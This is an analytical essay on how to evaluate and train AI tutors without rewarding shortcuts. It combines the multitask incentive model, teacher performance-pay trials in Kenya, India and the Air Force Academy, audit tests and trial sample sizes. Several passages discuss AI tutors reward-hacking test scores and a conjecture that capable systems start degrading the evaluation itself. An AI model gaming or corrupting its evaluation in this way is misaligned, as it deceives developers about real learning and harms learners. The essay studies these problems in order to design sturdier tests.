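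In a simple version of the model, a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on higher-order thinking, and only the total, t₁ + t₂, affects how tiring the job is. The school pays a₁ per unit of t₁ and a₂ per unit of t₂. The teacher will do some of both only if a₁ = a₂, since otherwise moving effort to the better-paid task earns more. But the school can't measure higher-order thinking, so a₂ is zero, and any bonus for basic skills draws all the effort away from higher-order thinking. If the school needs both, it does best to set a₁ to zero too and pay a fixed salary. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

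A bonus does less harm when the tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, a bonus for teaching basic skills also leads to more teaching of thinking.

For an AI tutor, the equivalent of a fixed salary is keeping test scores out of its training. A developer who wants to train on scores needs a test on which real teaching is the best way to raise them.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems, where gaming is usually called "reward hacking". In this version, the system's behaviour depends partly on what the evaluation rewards and partly on what the designer values. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the evaluation's share. A quality that the evaluation measures has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and w is its true importance. An unmeasured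 quality has an effective weight of only (1 − λ)w.

Suppose a lesson has two equally important qualities, only one of which is measured. With w and r both equal to 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the time spent on it, the tutor will spend 40 minutes of a 50-minute lesson on the measured quality and 10 on the other, although the ideal split would be 25 minutes each.

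Wang and Huang prove that a system of this kind always puts too little effort into qualities the evaluation leaves out. But they assume that each unit of effort improves only one quality. They accept that the distortion shrinks when qualities overlap, but say it disappears only if the overlap is perfect.

Their formula doesn't support their further claim that a single overall score makes things worse because it compresses every quality into one number. If the score gave every quality its true weight, r would equal w throughout and there would be no distortion. A test of understanding can therefore produce a single number, as long as real teaching raises it most.

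### A worked example

Suppose a minute of drilling with the formula on screen adds 3 points to the immediate quiz, and a minute of real teaching adds 1. Each of the three conditions then leaves only a fraction of those points. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Test | One minute of the shortcut | One minute of real teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate quiz | 3 | 1 |
| With the AI removed | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
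| And after a delay | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| And with unfamiliar problems | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Over twenty minutes, the shortcut would lead 60 points to 20 on the quiz but trail 3 to about 14 on the strictest test. In this example, the shortcut still leads when the AI is removed, but falls behind when the test is also delayed.

Suppose a different shortcut also adds 3 points a minute to the quiz. The tutor drills a procedure that learners can carry out alone, remember well, and apply to nearly every new problem on the test. If all of its effect survives the removal of help, 90% survives the delay and 90% survives the new problems, it adds 3 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 points a minute. That is more than three times what real teaching adds, so a tutor trained on the strictest test would still learn to use this shortcut.

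The test resists only shortcuts that stop working when assistance is removed, time passes or the problems are new. A shortcut can lose most of its effect and still beat real teaching. If it starts at 3 points a minute, it wins by keeping more than 24% of its effect, because real teaching produces 0.72 points a minute and 3 × 0.24 = 0.72.

Multiplying the shares is only correct if each one describes what is left after the previous condition. Suppose researchers measured them separately and found that removal and delay each halved the shortcut's effect. If both eliminated the same half, for instance because learners had never tried to memorise the formula on the screen, the two together would leave 50%, not 25%. If all three conditions overlapped completely, only the harshest would matter. The shortcut would then add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points and real teaching 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, a much narrower lead.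 The conditions can also reinforce each other. Someone with a half-remembered formula might manage a familiar question but fail an unfamiliar one. None of the AI trials described so far varied all three conditions for the same lesson, so they don't show which pattern is more common.

Raising the pass mark is no substitute for changing these shares. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which takes a certain amount of effort, or try a manipulation that takes less effort but may fail. In the model, the pass mark affects who chooses each option, but the overall pattern depends on how much effort the options take and how well they work. People just short of the mark choose manipulation wherever it is set.

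### When several scores are better than one

A school can also make shortcuts less attractive by adding up scores on different kinds of question. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework answers adds 3 marks to that piece of work alone. Cheating is the fastest way to raise either mark. But if the two count equally and marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 4 marks in total and an hour of cheating adds only 3. Studying stays ahead as long as each piece of work counts for less than two-thirds of the grade.

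The general result depends on how quickly a student can get the same marks without studying. Matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying homework, or 80 minutes in all. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, the total would be only 48 minutes. In that case, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that no grading rule under which better marks earn a better grade can make a rational student study. When some such rule does work, a simple weighted sum of the marks works too.

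This is a good reason to report scores at several distances from the lesson and reward all of them. A tutor might need one shortcut for medical tests, another for football cameras and a third for explanations, whereas real teaching would help with all three. Rewarding them all doesn't help against a shortcut that works on everything. About 18 seconds of the shortcut that adds 2.43 points a minute can replace a minute of real teaching, and changing the weights can't fix that. The school would have to add a kind of question on which the shortcut fails.

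Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the person setting the rule knows how each kind of effort affects each score. For an AI tutor, the developer would have to know every teaching move the tutor might learn in training, and no developer does.

### Are shortcuts fragile?

The most doubtful of the argument's three premises so far is that shortcuts fade or fail on new problems. Some do, such as the "mastery" rule in the Tennessee trial, which greatly increased pupils' streaks of correct answers but made no visible difference a week later. But a shortcut only has to raise the score more than it raises understanding, so by definition it need not fade or fail on new problems.

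Some formal models assume that gaming has no lasting effect on ability. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), an agent faces a series of tests, moving up a level after passing one and down a level after failing. Gaming and improvement raise the current result equally, and gaming takes less effort, but only improvement changes the agent's lasting ability. Drilling a formula doesn't fit this assumption, because a learner may remember the formula for years and still have no idea why a rare disease produces so many false alarms.

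Even if most shortcuts are fragile, a single robust one can also be a problem. Suppose a tutor could use any of 100 shortcuts, of which 99 add 0.15 points a minute on the strictest test and one adds 2.43. On average they add about 0.17, far less than real teaching. But training selects for whatever raises the score most, so it will tend to find the stronger shortcut if it runs for long enough.

### Is understanding durable and general?

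The shares for real teaching, 0.9 after the delay and 0.8 on unfamiliar problems, are generous. In the trial with law and medicine students, those who learned with counts alone kept at most about 60% of their gain after eight weeks. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most people who had memorised the general's story didn't think to use it.

If only 20% of the effect of real teaching carried over to an unfamiliar problem, real teaching would add 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points a minute, against 0.15 for the fragile shortcut. Over a twenty-minute lesson, it would be ahead by only 0.6 points, which no ordinary trial could detect. An unfamiliar problem is therefore useful only when it reduces the gain from the shortcut much more than the gain from real teaching.

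A tutor can make transfer more likely by using examples that differ in their surface details. Rewarding the tutor for far transfer, rather than for results on the immediate quiz, gives it a reason to do so.

### Can the AI influence the test?

The example also assumes that the tutor can raise scores only through its lessons. Wang and Huang distinguish two cases. In their Goodhart regime, the evaluation is fixed and the system shifts effort towards what the evaluation measures. In their Campbell regime, the system also makes the evaluation less accurate, for example by producing work that is harder to assess.

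A better test helps in the first case but may not in the second, where a capable system could degrade the test faster than people improve it. Wang and Huang conjecture, but haven't proved, that systems switch to degrading the test once their capability passes some threshold, because the returns to honest work diminish while the gains from degrading the test grow.

Part of their supporting argument applies less well to tests of learners. They expect evaluation to get harder as systems become more capable, because the systems' outputs become longer and more complex. In a test of understanding, the marker reads what a learner writes a month later, and a fourteen-year-old's answer doesn't get harder to mark because her tutor has improved. But the tutor spends hours with the people who will take the test, and may affect how hard they try or whether they turn up. To keep the premise true, someone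 other than the tutor has to choose the questions, run the test and account for every learner who started.

### Tests worth teaching to

Some people think a good enough test would make all this unnecessary, because teaching to it would be the same as teaching the subject. *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* (Koretz, 1996) describes how this idea spread among American school reformers after the testing programmes of the 1980s inflated scores. The reformers wanted tests "worth teaching to", with essays, portfolios and hands-on experiments in place of multiple choice.

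The forum post *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"* uses multiplication tables as an example. If a test always asks for 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, a school can teach those two answers and nothing else. When the questions are drawn at random from all hundred products, a pupil who knows only two of them can expect to score 2%, so the best preparation is to learn the whole table. The post suggests drawing a fixed number of questions from each level of difficulty, so that no year gets an unusually easy test.

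This works for multiplication tables because the possible questions are everything the school wants pupils to know. It works much less well for understanding. A school could write endless medical-test problems by changing the percentages, but one formula solves them all. The test family (the set of problems that the test writers or their procedure could produce) therefore has to vary in structure as well as in numbers, so that no method that is easier to teach than understanding works on most of the problems. It also has to include everything the school cares about, in roughly the right proportions, and the tutor mustn't be able to predict which questions will come up. Commenters on the post point out that some goals, such as holding a conversation in Spanish, are hard to test at all without a skilled examiner for each pupil.

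Koretz agrees that if a test were broad enough and its questions stayed secret, teaching to the test and teaching the subject would be the same thing. But he thinks most subjects are too large for this to be affordable. Fairness also conflicts with novelty. To compare this year's scores with last year's, the two tests have to be similar, and the more similar they are, the less it helps to replace the questions. In a study by Koretz and colleagues, pupils did about as well on a parallel version of their district's test as on the test itself, but on average much worse on other tests of the same subject.

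More ambitious questions have the same problem, and Koretz argues that they may be easier to coach. A test has room for only a few long tasks, and pupils who do well on one often do badly on the next because each has its own peculiarities. A tutor that prepares learners for those peculiarities can raise scores a lot without teaching much. The same objection applies to far-transfer questions. If a test had three of them, one about helmets, it would become much easier to game if the helmet question leaked.

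A very broad test can also discourage people from studying. Lazear compares testing with catching speeding drivers in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), and in the earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), he likens the body of knowledge to all the roads that police might watch. Suppose an exam covers one of ten topics, chosen at random, and is worth 10 points. Learning any one topic adds 1 point on average. A pupil who finds this worth the effort will learn all ten, but one who would study a topic only if it added at least 3 points will learn none. If the school announced the topic, the second pupil would learn it, but the first might drop the other nine. Lazear concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what is required.

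Matrix sampling, one of Koretz's remedies, suits developers comparing tutors better than it suits schools. Test writers produce far more questions than anyone could answer in a sitting, and each pupil gets a different selection. This gives a good estimate for a group but a poor one for each individual, and Koretz reports that school testing programmes without reliable individual scores have been hard to sustain politically. A developer comparing two tutors needs only the group averages. If 100 learners each answered 6 questions from a pool of 60, each question would get about ten answers, and coaching for any one question would raise the average very little. The developer would still have to pay for 60 good questions, and for new ones whenever training had made the old ones familiar.

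## What teachers did when paid or judged by test scores

Schools judged teachers by test scores long before anyone trained an AI tutor on them. Like the tutor in the worked example, a teacher judged this way can raise scores through real teaching or by other means. Economists have compared gains on the scores that counted with results on later or different tests. In some places the gains didn't carry over at all, and in one they appeared on almost everything the researchers measured.

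### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

How well a professor teaches is usually hard to measure, because stronger students may choose certain professors. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this to measure how each introductory calculus professor affected students' results in calculus and in the required courses that build on it, such as physics and aeronautics.

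Their data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Every calculus class had the same syllabus and took the same exams at the same time. Each professor marked one question for all the students, so nobody could help their own class by marking generously. But the professors all had a copy of the exam in advance, so they could teach to it.

A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus scores raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors' effects on students' performance in later courses varied by about the same amount. Carrell and West found a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings on the two measures, so those who ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked seventh highest on calculus scores.

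Carrell and West conclude that professors who raise calculus scores harm their students' later results on average. The evidence for harm is weaker than the correlation of −0.68 makes it look. They also estimate directly how the two effects vary together, which gives a correlation of only about −0.15, with a confidence interval that includes both positive and negative values. It is safer to conclude that the calculus gains showed no sign of carrying over. By comparison, Carrell and West cite a study of schoolteachers in which 20% of a teacher's effect on scores lasted into the next year.

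Professors who had taught for more than three years ranked lower than newer ones on their students' calculus scores but higher on their students' results in later courses. This comparison uses the same estimates for individual professors as the rankings do, so it isn't an independent check. Carrell and West speculate that newer professors kept closely to what the exam covered, while experienced ones taught more broadly. Another possible explanation is that students with a disappointing calculus grade worked harder afterwards, in which case their later results would partly reflect effort.

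Some professors taught both introductory calculus and a later course. Those who raised scores in the first also tended to raise them in the second, but these gains had little to do with how well their calculus students did later under other professors. So a tutor whose students do well on every quiz may just be consistently good at preparing them for the next one. The later courses at the Academy came after a delay and also covered new material, so the study can't separate their effects.

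Students' ratings of their professors were no better a guide. Students of higher-rated professors tended to score higher in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but do worse later (−0.31). In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) similarly found that teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings. Their data came from Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random.

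In a 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues estimated a large gap between the best and worst of those teachers, about 43% of a standard deviation in later performance. They also argue that good teachers are especially likely to get bad ratings when teaching to the test works very well, as it can with multiple-choice exams. Their result concerns ratings, so it supports the Academy's finding about student evaluations more than its finding about exam scores.

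### Prizes in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a two-year programme in western Kenya in which a Dutch charity rewarded teachers for exam scores. In 1998 the researchers randomly selected 50 of 100 primary schools to take part. The charity gave prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary, to teachers in the schools that scored highest or improved most on district exams.

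The charity didn't want to reward teachers for keeping weak pupils away from the exams, so it gave pupils who missed them a very low score, about 13 out of 100 on average. Pupils who took the exams in the second year averaged 38, so persuading an average pupil to turn up added about 25 points to the school's total without any teaching.

Teachers seem to have noticed this. By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula, and the share of pupils taking the exams was 7 percentage points higher. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that exam attendance accounted for about two-thirds of the lead. An extra 7 percent of pupils gaining 25 points each raises the average by about 1.8 points per pupil, or 0.14 standard deviations. Better exam scores added only about 0.08 standard deviations.

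The charity also gave its own exams in every school, which did not affect the prizes. The table shows the programme schools' lead in standard deviations, adjusted for earlier scores.

| Year | District exams (rewarded) | Charity's exams (unrewarded) | Format of the charity's exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | Multiple choice, like the district exams |
| Second | 0.14 | −0.02 | Mostly fill in the blank |

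The second row looks like a case of gaming that a new format exposed. However, the 0.14 is only borderline significant, and the difference between the two exams could be chance. The charity's English exam provides some further evidence. Its harder part had 4 multiple-choice questions and 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. Pupils in programme schools did better on the multiple-choice questions by 3.6 percentage points and on the others by 2.2, a small but statistically significant difference. Teachers in exam-preparation sessions tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, which would produce this pattern, although four questions provide little evidence.

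Teachers were absent about 20% of the time before the programme, and the prizes didn't change that. Teachers didn't set more homework either. But in the second year, headmasters in programme schools were 7 percentage points more likely to report exam-preparation sessions.

A year after the prizes ended, the lead on the formula had almost disappeared, and attendance at the exams was back to normal. The lead in exam scores had fallen to 0.08 standard deviations, but this estimate is so imprecise that pupils could have kept all of their gain or lost all of it, so it doesn't show whether the learning lasted.

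### Bonuses in India

A larger trial in India, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011), had a much better result. The researchers randomly chose 200 government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh for bonuses and compared them with 100 others. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average mathematics and language scores, though in the first year only improvement above a threshold counted. The bonus depended on the teacher's own pupils in half of the bonus schools and on the whole school in the other half. It averaged about 3% of annual salary.

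After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. The researchers had designed the tests to show whether such gains came from coaching. About 70% of the questions were "mechanical" and looked like textbook exercises. The other 30% were "conceptual" and tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar way. The bonus schools did better on both kinds, and the two gains did not differ significantly.

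They also did about as well on questions that teachers couldn't have seen before:

| Kind of question, second year | Comparison schools | Bonus schools' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Used in an earlier test | 42.0% | 4.3 points |
| New | 32.8% | 3.9 points |
| Multiple choice | 39.1% | 4.2 points |
| Open answer | 31.1% | 3.7 points |

Pupils in the bonus schools were also ahead in science and social studies, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, though neither subject counted towards the bonus. A child who reads better can learn more from a social studies textbook, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the improvement in mathematics and language could account for nearly all of the difference in these two subjects.

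Glewwe and colleagues were cautious about an earlier version of these results because pupils might have used test-taking tricks on the multiple-choice questions in unfamiliar formats and other subjects. The gains on open-answer questions make this explanation less likely for mathematics and language. But a conceptual question on the same topic is still fairly near transfer, and the trial had no delayed test after the bonuses stopped. Incentives don't reliably produce even these gains. In two experiments cited by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, in New York and Tennessee, performance pay for teachers had no effect on learning.

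In the multitask model, paying for scores does harm by drawing effort away from better teaching. To explain why the bonuses helped in India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that this matters less when teachers make little effort to begin with. In a national survey of Indian primary schools, a quarter of teachers were absent on a given day and less than half were doing any teaching. If a bonus gets an idle teacher to drill arithmetic, her pupils lose nothing. The researchers also suspect that drilling was not much worse than ordinary lessons, because Indian schools already focus on exams. The bonuses didn't improve teachers' attendance, but teachers who were present taught more.

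This can't be the whole explanation, because the Kenyan schools had many idle teachers too. Individual bonuses may have been stronger incentives than prizes for a whole school. In India, schools with individual bonuses gained 0.28 standard deviations across the two subjects, compared with 0.15 for schools with group bonuses. But the gain with group bonuses was about the same as the gain on Kenya's rewarded exams, so group rewards alone don't explain why Kenyan students gained so little on the unrewarded exams.

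The tests themselves may also explain the difference between the two trials' results. Kenyan teachers were preparing pupils for exams that were almost entirely multiple choice and followed a well-known format. Indian teachers faced tests with unfamiliar questions, so coaching for one fixed format would have earned them less. If that is right, novelty in India mainly made gaming less worthwhile rather than exposing it. This is only a plausible guess, because the two trials differed in many other ways, including the teachers' training.

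### Score inflation and audit tests

Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds any rise in what the scores are supposed to measure. Researchers usually detect it with an audit test, a second exam on the same content that carries no reward. Teachers have little reason to coach for an audit test, so a gain on it is more likely to be real. The charity's exams in Kenya served as audit tests.

In a Kentucky programme that rewarded teachers for scores, Koretz estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test. Gains on another test were much smaller, according to Glewwe and colleagues. If those gains were 0.15 standard deviations, for example, and the two tests covered the same content, roughly 70% of the rise on the rewarded test would be inflation.

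Chicago penalised low scores by holding pupils back and putting their schools on probation. Glewwe and colleagues report that Jacob (2005) found that this raised scores, most of all in the skills the high-stakes exam tested. Jacob's study was not a randomised experiment, so something else could have raised scores in those years, but a general improvement in schooling would not obviously favour the skills on one exam.

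A district that switches to a new test unintentionally audits its scores on the old one. If its pupils had really been learning more, most of the earlier rise in scores should carry over to the new test. A new test that closely resembles the old one would reveal little, as with the parallel version in Koretz's district. In Kenya, the charity's multiple-choice exams in the first year also showed no sign of a problem. An audit test should therefore cover the same topics as the rewarded test but change the wording and format.

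If the topics differ as well, the comparison becomes hard to interpret. Pupils who have spent a year on fractions will gain less on an exam that is half geometry, even if nobody coached them. Pupils may also not try on an exam that doesn't count, which would look like score inflation. Giving the audit to a comparison group, as the charity did, mostly controls for low effort, since neither group has much reason to try.

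An audit test also has to stay unrewarded. If a developer trains a tutor on one test and then keeps whichever version does best on the audit, the tutor is being selected for its audit score too. Selecting this way once probably does little damage, but after fifty versions the developer would need a new audit.

### Paying for ranks instead of scores

Any scheme that pays teachers for improvement since last year's test, like the one in India, faces Koretz's conflict between fairness and novelty, because good teachers lose money if the new test is harder.

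In 2009, the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed "pay for percentile", a scheme meant to stop teachers gaming test-based pay. As Carrell and West summarise it, a teacher's pay depends on how her pupils rank among comparable pupils, and every test consists entirely of new questions.

Each pupil is compared with 100 pupils who started the year level with her but had other teachers. If she finishes ahead of 60 of them, her teacher gets a score of 60 for her, and the class average of these scores determines the teacher's pay. If the test is harder than expected and everybody scores 15 points lower, she is still ahead of the same 60. Because only the order counts, the test writers can discard every old question, so teachers gain nothing by coaching pupils on last year's answers.

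New questions can still be predictable. A pupil who has learned never to leave a blank will gain on any multiple-choice test, even if its questions are new. The test writers would also have to vary the format and the kind of problem. Using ranks makes this easier too.

Ranks also can't show whether pupils are learning more than they used to. If every teacher switched from explaining to drilling, and the drilling worked equally well for all of them, each pupil's rank would stay the same while understanding fell. A school system that based pay on ranks would still need to give a sample of pupils an occasional audit test that repeats some questions from year to year.

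Ranks have fewer drawbacks for a developer comparing AI tutors. Muralidharan and Sundararaman decided against a tournament with fixed prizes mainly because schools could understand a simple formula more easily, and that concern doesn't apply to an AI tutor. Learners of both tutors can also take the same new test on the same day. But ranking requires a comparison group, so if one model would otherwise teach everybody, the developer would have to keep some learners with an older version or a human teacher.

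### What carries over to an AI tutor

Teachers in Kenya took time to work out how the prizes were awarded. Their schools' lead in scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, and some teachers apparently didn't realise until the first prize-giving that absent pupils counted against them. A developer would probably find a loophole like this much faster through training, because they can try thousands of variations on a lesson with thousands of learners and give the highest-scoring one to everybody the next day. A professor at the Academy who found a good trick for the calculus exam used it on classes of about 20, and colleagues might never hear of it.

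A larger search can also find shortcuts that no teacher would think of or have the patience to carry out. The tricks teachers have used are therefore a useful but incomplete list of things to guard against.

The gains in India may not carry over to AI tutors. The bonuses there seem to have worked by getting teachers to do more, but an AI tutor has no idle time. A reward mostly changes how it teaches lessons it would have given anyway, and the multitask model predicts harm in that situation. But training can make a tutor more skilled, which a bonus can't directly do for a teacher. The Indian bonuses had larger effects among teachers with more education and training, so they may have brought out skills those teachers already had. An AI tutor might acquire such skills through training on a good enough test.

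Developers also have a large advantage over these economists because they can record everything an AI tutor does. In Kenya, 75% of the teachers surveyed claimed to have set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Observers watched each teacher for only one class period a year, and the evidence on exam-preparation sessions came from headmasters. Carrell and West had no lesson records that could have shown why some professors' students did better later.

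With full logs of an AI's lessons, a developer could count the minutes spent on drilling, search for practice questions that resemble the test, and see whether either increased during training. But nobody can read millions of lessons, so someone would have to decide what to look for, and a shortcut that nobody had thought of could go unnoticed. Even from a complete log of twenty similar problems in a row, the developer couldn't tell whether the learner was memorising a procedure or starting to see why it works, so they would still have to test the learner.

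## Estimating the AI's effect: comparison groups, sample size and noise

Suppose learners have a lesson with an AI tutor and, a month later, get 70% of unfamiliar problems right without its help. That score alone doesn't show whether the tutor helped. The same people might have scored 70% without any lesson, or 80% after an hour with a textbook. To estimate the tutor's effect, a developer has to compare its learners with similar people who spent the time differently, and test enough people to tell a real difference from noise.

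### A design with two comparison groups

Trattner sets out a full protocol for testing AI fact-checking tools, and most of it would work for any kind of tutor:

1. Everyone judges some claims without AI, which gives a baseline score.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to one of four practice sessions. In one, an AI gives its verdict on each claim immediately. In another, it shows the evidence and makes people commit to a judgement before they see the same verdict. A third group checks similar claims without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time.
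3. In an optional "probe", people in the AI groups judge new claims with the AI randomly switched on or off.
4. After a delay of, for example, 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI.
5. The researchers tell people which claims were true.

Nobody sees the same claim in two stages. Where possible, the researchers also rotate the sets of claims, so that one person's baseline set is used in another's delayed test. Otherwise, low scores caused by a difficult final set could be mistaken for forgetting.

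The protocol estimates two quantities. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference that earlier practice makes to later, unassisted performance:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

Here c is practice with the AI, k is the comparator (what the other group did instead), and Y_later is the score a person would get on the delayed test. E is the average over people and test questions. Nobody can do both c and k, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their average scores estimates the ETE. Each estimate holds only for the comparator, delay, access rule and distance from the lesson that the study used.

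The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is the difference that having the tool makes right now, among people who have all had the same practice:

TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, tool on) − Y_now(c, tool off)]

TRC's name is a little misleading, as Trattner acknowledges. Someone who never learned to check claims would score much better with the tool than without it, so a high TRC doesn't show that the tool made anyone lose a skill.

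The random switching in the probe keeps the order of the items from biasing the estimate of TRC. In a study of health claims that Trattner describes, both AI groups had the AI for the first four probe claims and not for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the group that saw verdicts immediately, and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the group that judged first. But people may also have been more tired or better practised by the last four claims, so neither drop is a reliable estimate of TRC.

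A probe also gives people extra practice, which can change their scores on the delayed test. Trattner suggests giving the probe to a random subset of each group and estimating the ETE from the rest. A developer with few participants can leave out the probe.

### Why one comparison group isn't enough

Trattner gives an invented example in which people are right about 70% of claims on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone, and 60% after no practice. During the probe, the AI adds 20 percentage points.

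The ETE is then zero compared with practising alone and +10 points compared with no practice. If the developer had left out the group that did nothing, the two scores of 70% would show that the AI was no better than practice, but not whether either had taught people anything. Without the group that practised alone, the 10-point gain would seem to be due to the AI, although an hour of ordinary practice would have produced it too. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan", because the AI's 20-point advantage lasts only while people have the AI, and later they do no better than if they had practised alone.

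Recent trials have tended to use only one of these comparators. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Each spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated educational videos, and took an unassisted test straight afterwards. Those with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos. However, no group spent the hour working through GRE questions on their own, so the trial can't show how much of this gain came from the tutoring rather than from an hour of practice.

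*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) instead compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform for English secondary schools, with ordinary revision of the same science topic for 30 minutes a week. After four weeks, the pupils with Medly were ahead by 0.33 standard deviations. The control group could use whatever else they liked, including other digital platforms, so this estimates what Medly adds to the revision pupils would do anyway. That is probably the more useful comparison for a school deciding whether to buy it.

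A school can choose between Tutor A and Tutor B by comparing them, but it needs a third group that uses a worksheet to find out whether the better tutor is worse than the worksheet.

### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and the AI group and the practice group both average 70%. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points. The AI could be much better or much worse than practice, so it would be wrong to report that the two work equally well.

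To show that the groups perform equally well, the researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, for instance 5 points either way. They can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside those limits. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. In this example the interval runs from −6.6 to +6.6, so the result is inconclusive. If there were no true difference, the trial would need about 274 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

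Northcutt and colleagues used this method to compare AI tutors with human ones. They set limits of 4.09 points, and the AI tutors passed, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better. But the limits were generous. The AI tutors' advantage over unrelated videos was 6.15 points, so a tutor could lose more than half of it and still count as equivalent. The actual interval rules out a loss of more than about a third.

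The test also had fewer than two degrees of freedom after adjusting for the many students who shared a human tutor. This suggests that a few tutors taught much of the human group, so the result may reflect those tutors more than human tutors in general. The trial's most striking claim, that one AI tutor matched human tutoring at 918 times lower cost, comes from one of a series of separate tests of individual tutors (p = 0.044), with no correction for the number of tests. If 12 tutors all fell just outside the limits and the tests were independent, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one would pass.

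The health-claims study that Trattner describes was inconclusive. Of 552 people, 474 came back after about eight days. Those who had judged the evidence first had 21% lower odds of a correct judgement than those who had seen the verdict immediately. The confidence interval ran from 38% lower to just above equal, so the difference narrowly missed significance, but the study couldn't show equivalence to within 5 points either. It would therefore be wrong to say that the order "made no difference". If anything, the estimate favours showing the verdict immediately.

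### How many people a trial needs

The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is √(2/n) standard deviations. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So the effect size d must equal 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives:

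n per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Because d is squared, an effect a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many people.

| True effect size (d) | People per group | If a fifth drop out | And if the test's reliability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 123 | 245 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 491 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | about 1,960 | about 3,930 |

The third column divides by 0.8, the share of people expected to stay. This gives the right number only on average, so a developer who needs a guaranteed minimum should recruit more.

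Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to lucky guesses and off days. If it is 0.5, half of the variation is noise. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations in what people really understand then shows up as only 0.07 standard deviations in their scores, and detecting it takes twice as many people. (If the 0.1 was already measured on the noisy test, this has been counted and the last column doesn't apply.)

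An effect of 0.1 is a realistic size to plan for. Contractor and Reyes cite a review by Kraft that found a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes with standardised tests. They also pooled 14 trials of generative AI with unassisted tests and found an effect of 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Almost none of these tests had a planned delay, and effects tend to shrink as the test moves further from the lesson.

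A trial that is too small will usually miss the effect, and it can exaggerate the effect when it does find one. If the true effect is 0.1 and each group has 98 people, the chance of a significant result is only about 11%, and any significant result has to be at least 0.28, nearly three times the true effect. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the literature will make AI tutors look much better, or much worse, than they are.

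Subgroups run into this problem first. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes put the AI group's lead at 0.28 standard deviations straight after the lesson and 0.21 a week later, while an earlier version had 0.27 for both. The later lead isn't quite significant (p = 0.068), but neither is the drop between the two tests, so the trial can't show whether the gain faded. They also report that gains faded for students who had the AI write for them, but by their figures only about seven students used it only that way. Those students' essays did get significantly worse relative to the control group's, but their lower score on the later knowledge test could easily be chance.

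### When whole classes are assigned

Schools often find it easier to give a tutor to a whole class than to half of one. But pupils in a class share a teacher, a timetable and often a similar level of attainment, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 pupils from 25 classes. The number of pupils has to go up by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

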